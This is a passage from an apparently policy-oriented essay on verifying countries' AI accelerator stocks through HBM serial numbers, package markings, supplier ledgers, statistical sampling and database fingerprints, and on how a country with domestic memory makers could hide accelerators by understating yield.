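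A packaging line has no known equivalent of the graphite. A machine that places dies on interposers may count its cycles, but the count is stored in a computer file that the factory can edit. Shipping papers and test logs can be altered too. Old packaging records could give a more precise total than graphite does, because accelerators are countable objects, but the records are much easier to forge.

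### Physical evidence in the accelerators

The accelerators themselves are physical evidence, and they last for years. An inspector can learn something about where and when an accelerator's parts were made by cutting it open, reading the markings on its package or querying its memory.

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found foreign parts in Huawei's Ascend 910C without needing any document from Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the company examined multiple samples. These were probably not chosen at random, so they can't show what share of Huawei's accelerators had foreign memory. If 20 randomly chosen accelerators all had foreign memory, an inspector could be 95 percent confident that at most 14 percent of the stock had Chinese memory.

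Package markings are quicker to check but easier to misread. According to the website 3DTested, a Huawei laptop processor marked "2035-CN" led to rumors that a Chinese foundry had made it. TechInsights found that the die came from TSMC and was identical to one in a 2020 phone processor. The "CN" probably meant that the chip was packaged in China, and "2035" appears to mean the 35th week of 2020. Read correctly, the marking was useful evidence that Huawei was using old stock. But anyone who can print on a package can change its marking.

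Data stored inside the memory is harder to change. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, requires each HBM stack to carry a read-only identification record. In JESD235A, an edition from the HBM2 generation, the record includes the manufacturer, the factory location, the year and week of manufacture, and a unique serial number. The serial number has 34 bits, which allows for 17 billion stacks. JESD235A has manufacturer codes only for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

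With serial numbers, an inspector could track each stack instead of comparing totals. If SK Hynix kept a list of the serial numbers it shipped to each packager, the inspector could cross off those found in declared accelerators, warehouses and scrap, and the remaining numbers would identify the missing stacks. This would involve little data, since the identification records from 4.5 million eight-stack accelerators would take up less than 400 megabytes.

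An inspector could test the memory makers' lists of serial numbers with a sample. If the inspector chose 300 declared accelerators at random, read the serial number of one memory stack in each and found them all on the lists, then probably at most about 1 percent of the declared stock has memory missing from the lists. The sample would not cover accelerators at undeclared sites. However, a single accelerator seized from a smuggler could prove a declaration false if its memory had gone to a country that never declared it.

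The accelerator's logic die can read the serial number through a test port, even while the memory is in use, so nobody has to open the package. But the accelerator's designer, such as Huawei or Nvidia, writes the software that does the reading and could make it return false numbers. JESD235A also requires a second test port with connections to the outside of the package. The memory maker decides what that port does, so a company like Samsung might be able to give inspectors a way to read its stacks without relying on the designer's software.

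Newer memory may store the same information, but this is unconfirmed. The chip-design company Cadence says the first test port has been part of every generation through HBM3, the type in the H100. The identification record in JESD235A has space for only eight memory channels, while HBM4 has 32, according to a JEDEC announcement on Business Wire. The layout must have changed, so JEDEC could have changed the serial number at the same time. Before relying on this method, an inspector would also need to know whether the memory makers kept lists of serial numbers by customer.

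### Foreign suppliers and domestic ones

All these checks work best on a country that buys its memory and packaging abroad. Its government can destroy its own invoices and lie about its data centers, but it can't alter Samsung's ledgers in South Korea. If those ledgers show enough memory stacks for 500,000 accelerators and the government declares 400,000, it has to account for the other 100,000.

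Such a government's best option is to buy through a third country, as Huawei's suppliers of smuggled memory apparently did. The gap then appears in the third country's balance. If a distributor there bought 400,000 stacks and can account for only 300,000, enough memory for 12,500 accelerators is missing. Inspectors can find this gap only if the third country lets them in.

A country with its own memory makers and packagers can hide many more accelerators. Its government could order all of these companies to write consistent false records, and three such records would be no better evidence than one. It might not need to falsify many numbers. If CXMT's true HBM yield in 2026 was 30 percent, the top of the reported range, and it declared 20 percent, it could hide about 585,000 eight-layer stacks from the estimated 90,000 wafers while reporting its wafer count accurately. At four stacks per accelerator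 and a packaging yield of 80 percent, that would be enough for 117,000 Ascend 950DTs.

The possible error grows with the industry. If CXMT uses 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects, each percentage point by which it understates its yield could hide enough stacks for 156,000 accelerators a year.

Inspectors could limit this by measuring the yield themselves. Yields usually improve as a factory gains experience, so a product's current yield is probably an upper limit on its earlier yields. Multiplying it by the number of wafers would give a ceiling on past output. The ceiling would be loose for the early years and would still depend on an honest count of wafers.

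Governments could also make old records harder to rewrite. A company could compute a digital fingerprint of its production database, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It could deposit the code with a foreign government without revealing anything about its customers. Years later, inspectors could check whether the database had changed. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the original entries were true, but a company has less reason to lie about its output before an agreement exists.

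Foreign records could still help with a country that makes only some of its memory. Suppose foreign ledgers show the country received enough stacks for 600,000 accelerators, and 60 out of 100 randomly chosen accelerators contain foreign memory. The estimated total is then about 1 million, with a 95 percent range of roughly 860,000 to 1.2 million. But inspectors would have to draw their sample from all the country's accelerators, including the hidden ones. If the government hid mainly accelerators with domestic memory, the sample would contain too much foreign memory and the estimated total would be too low.
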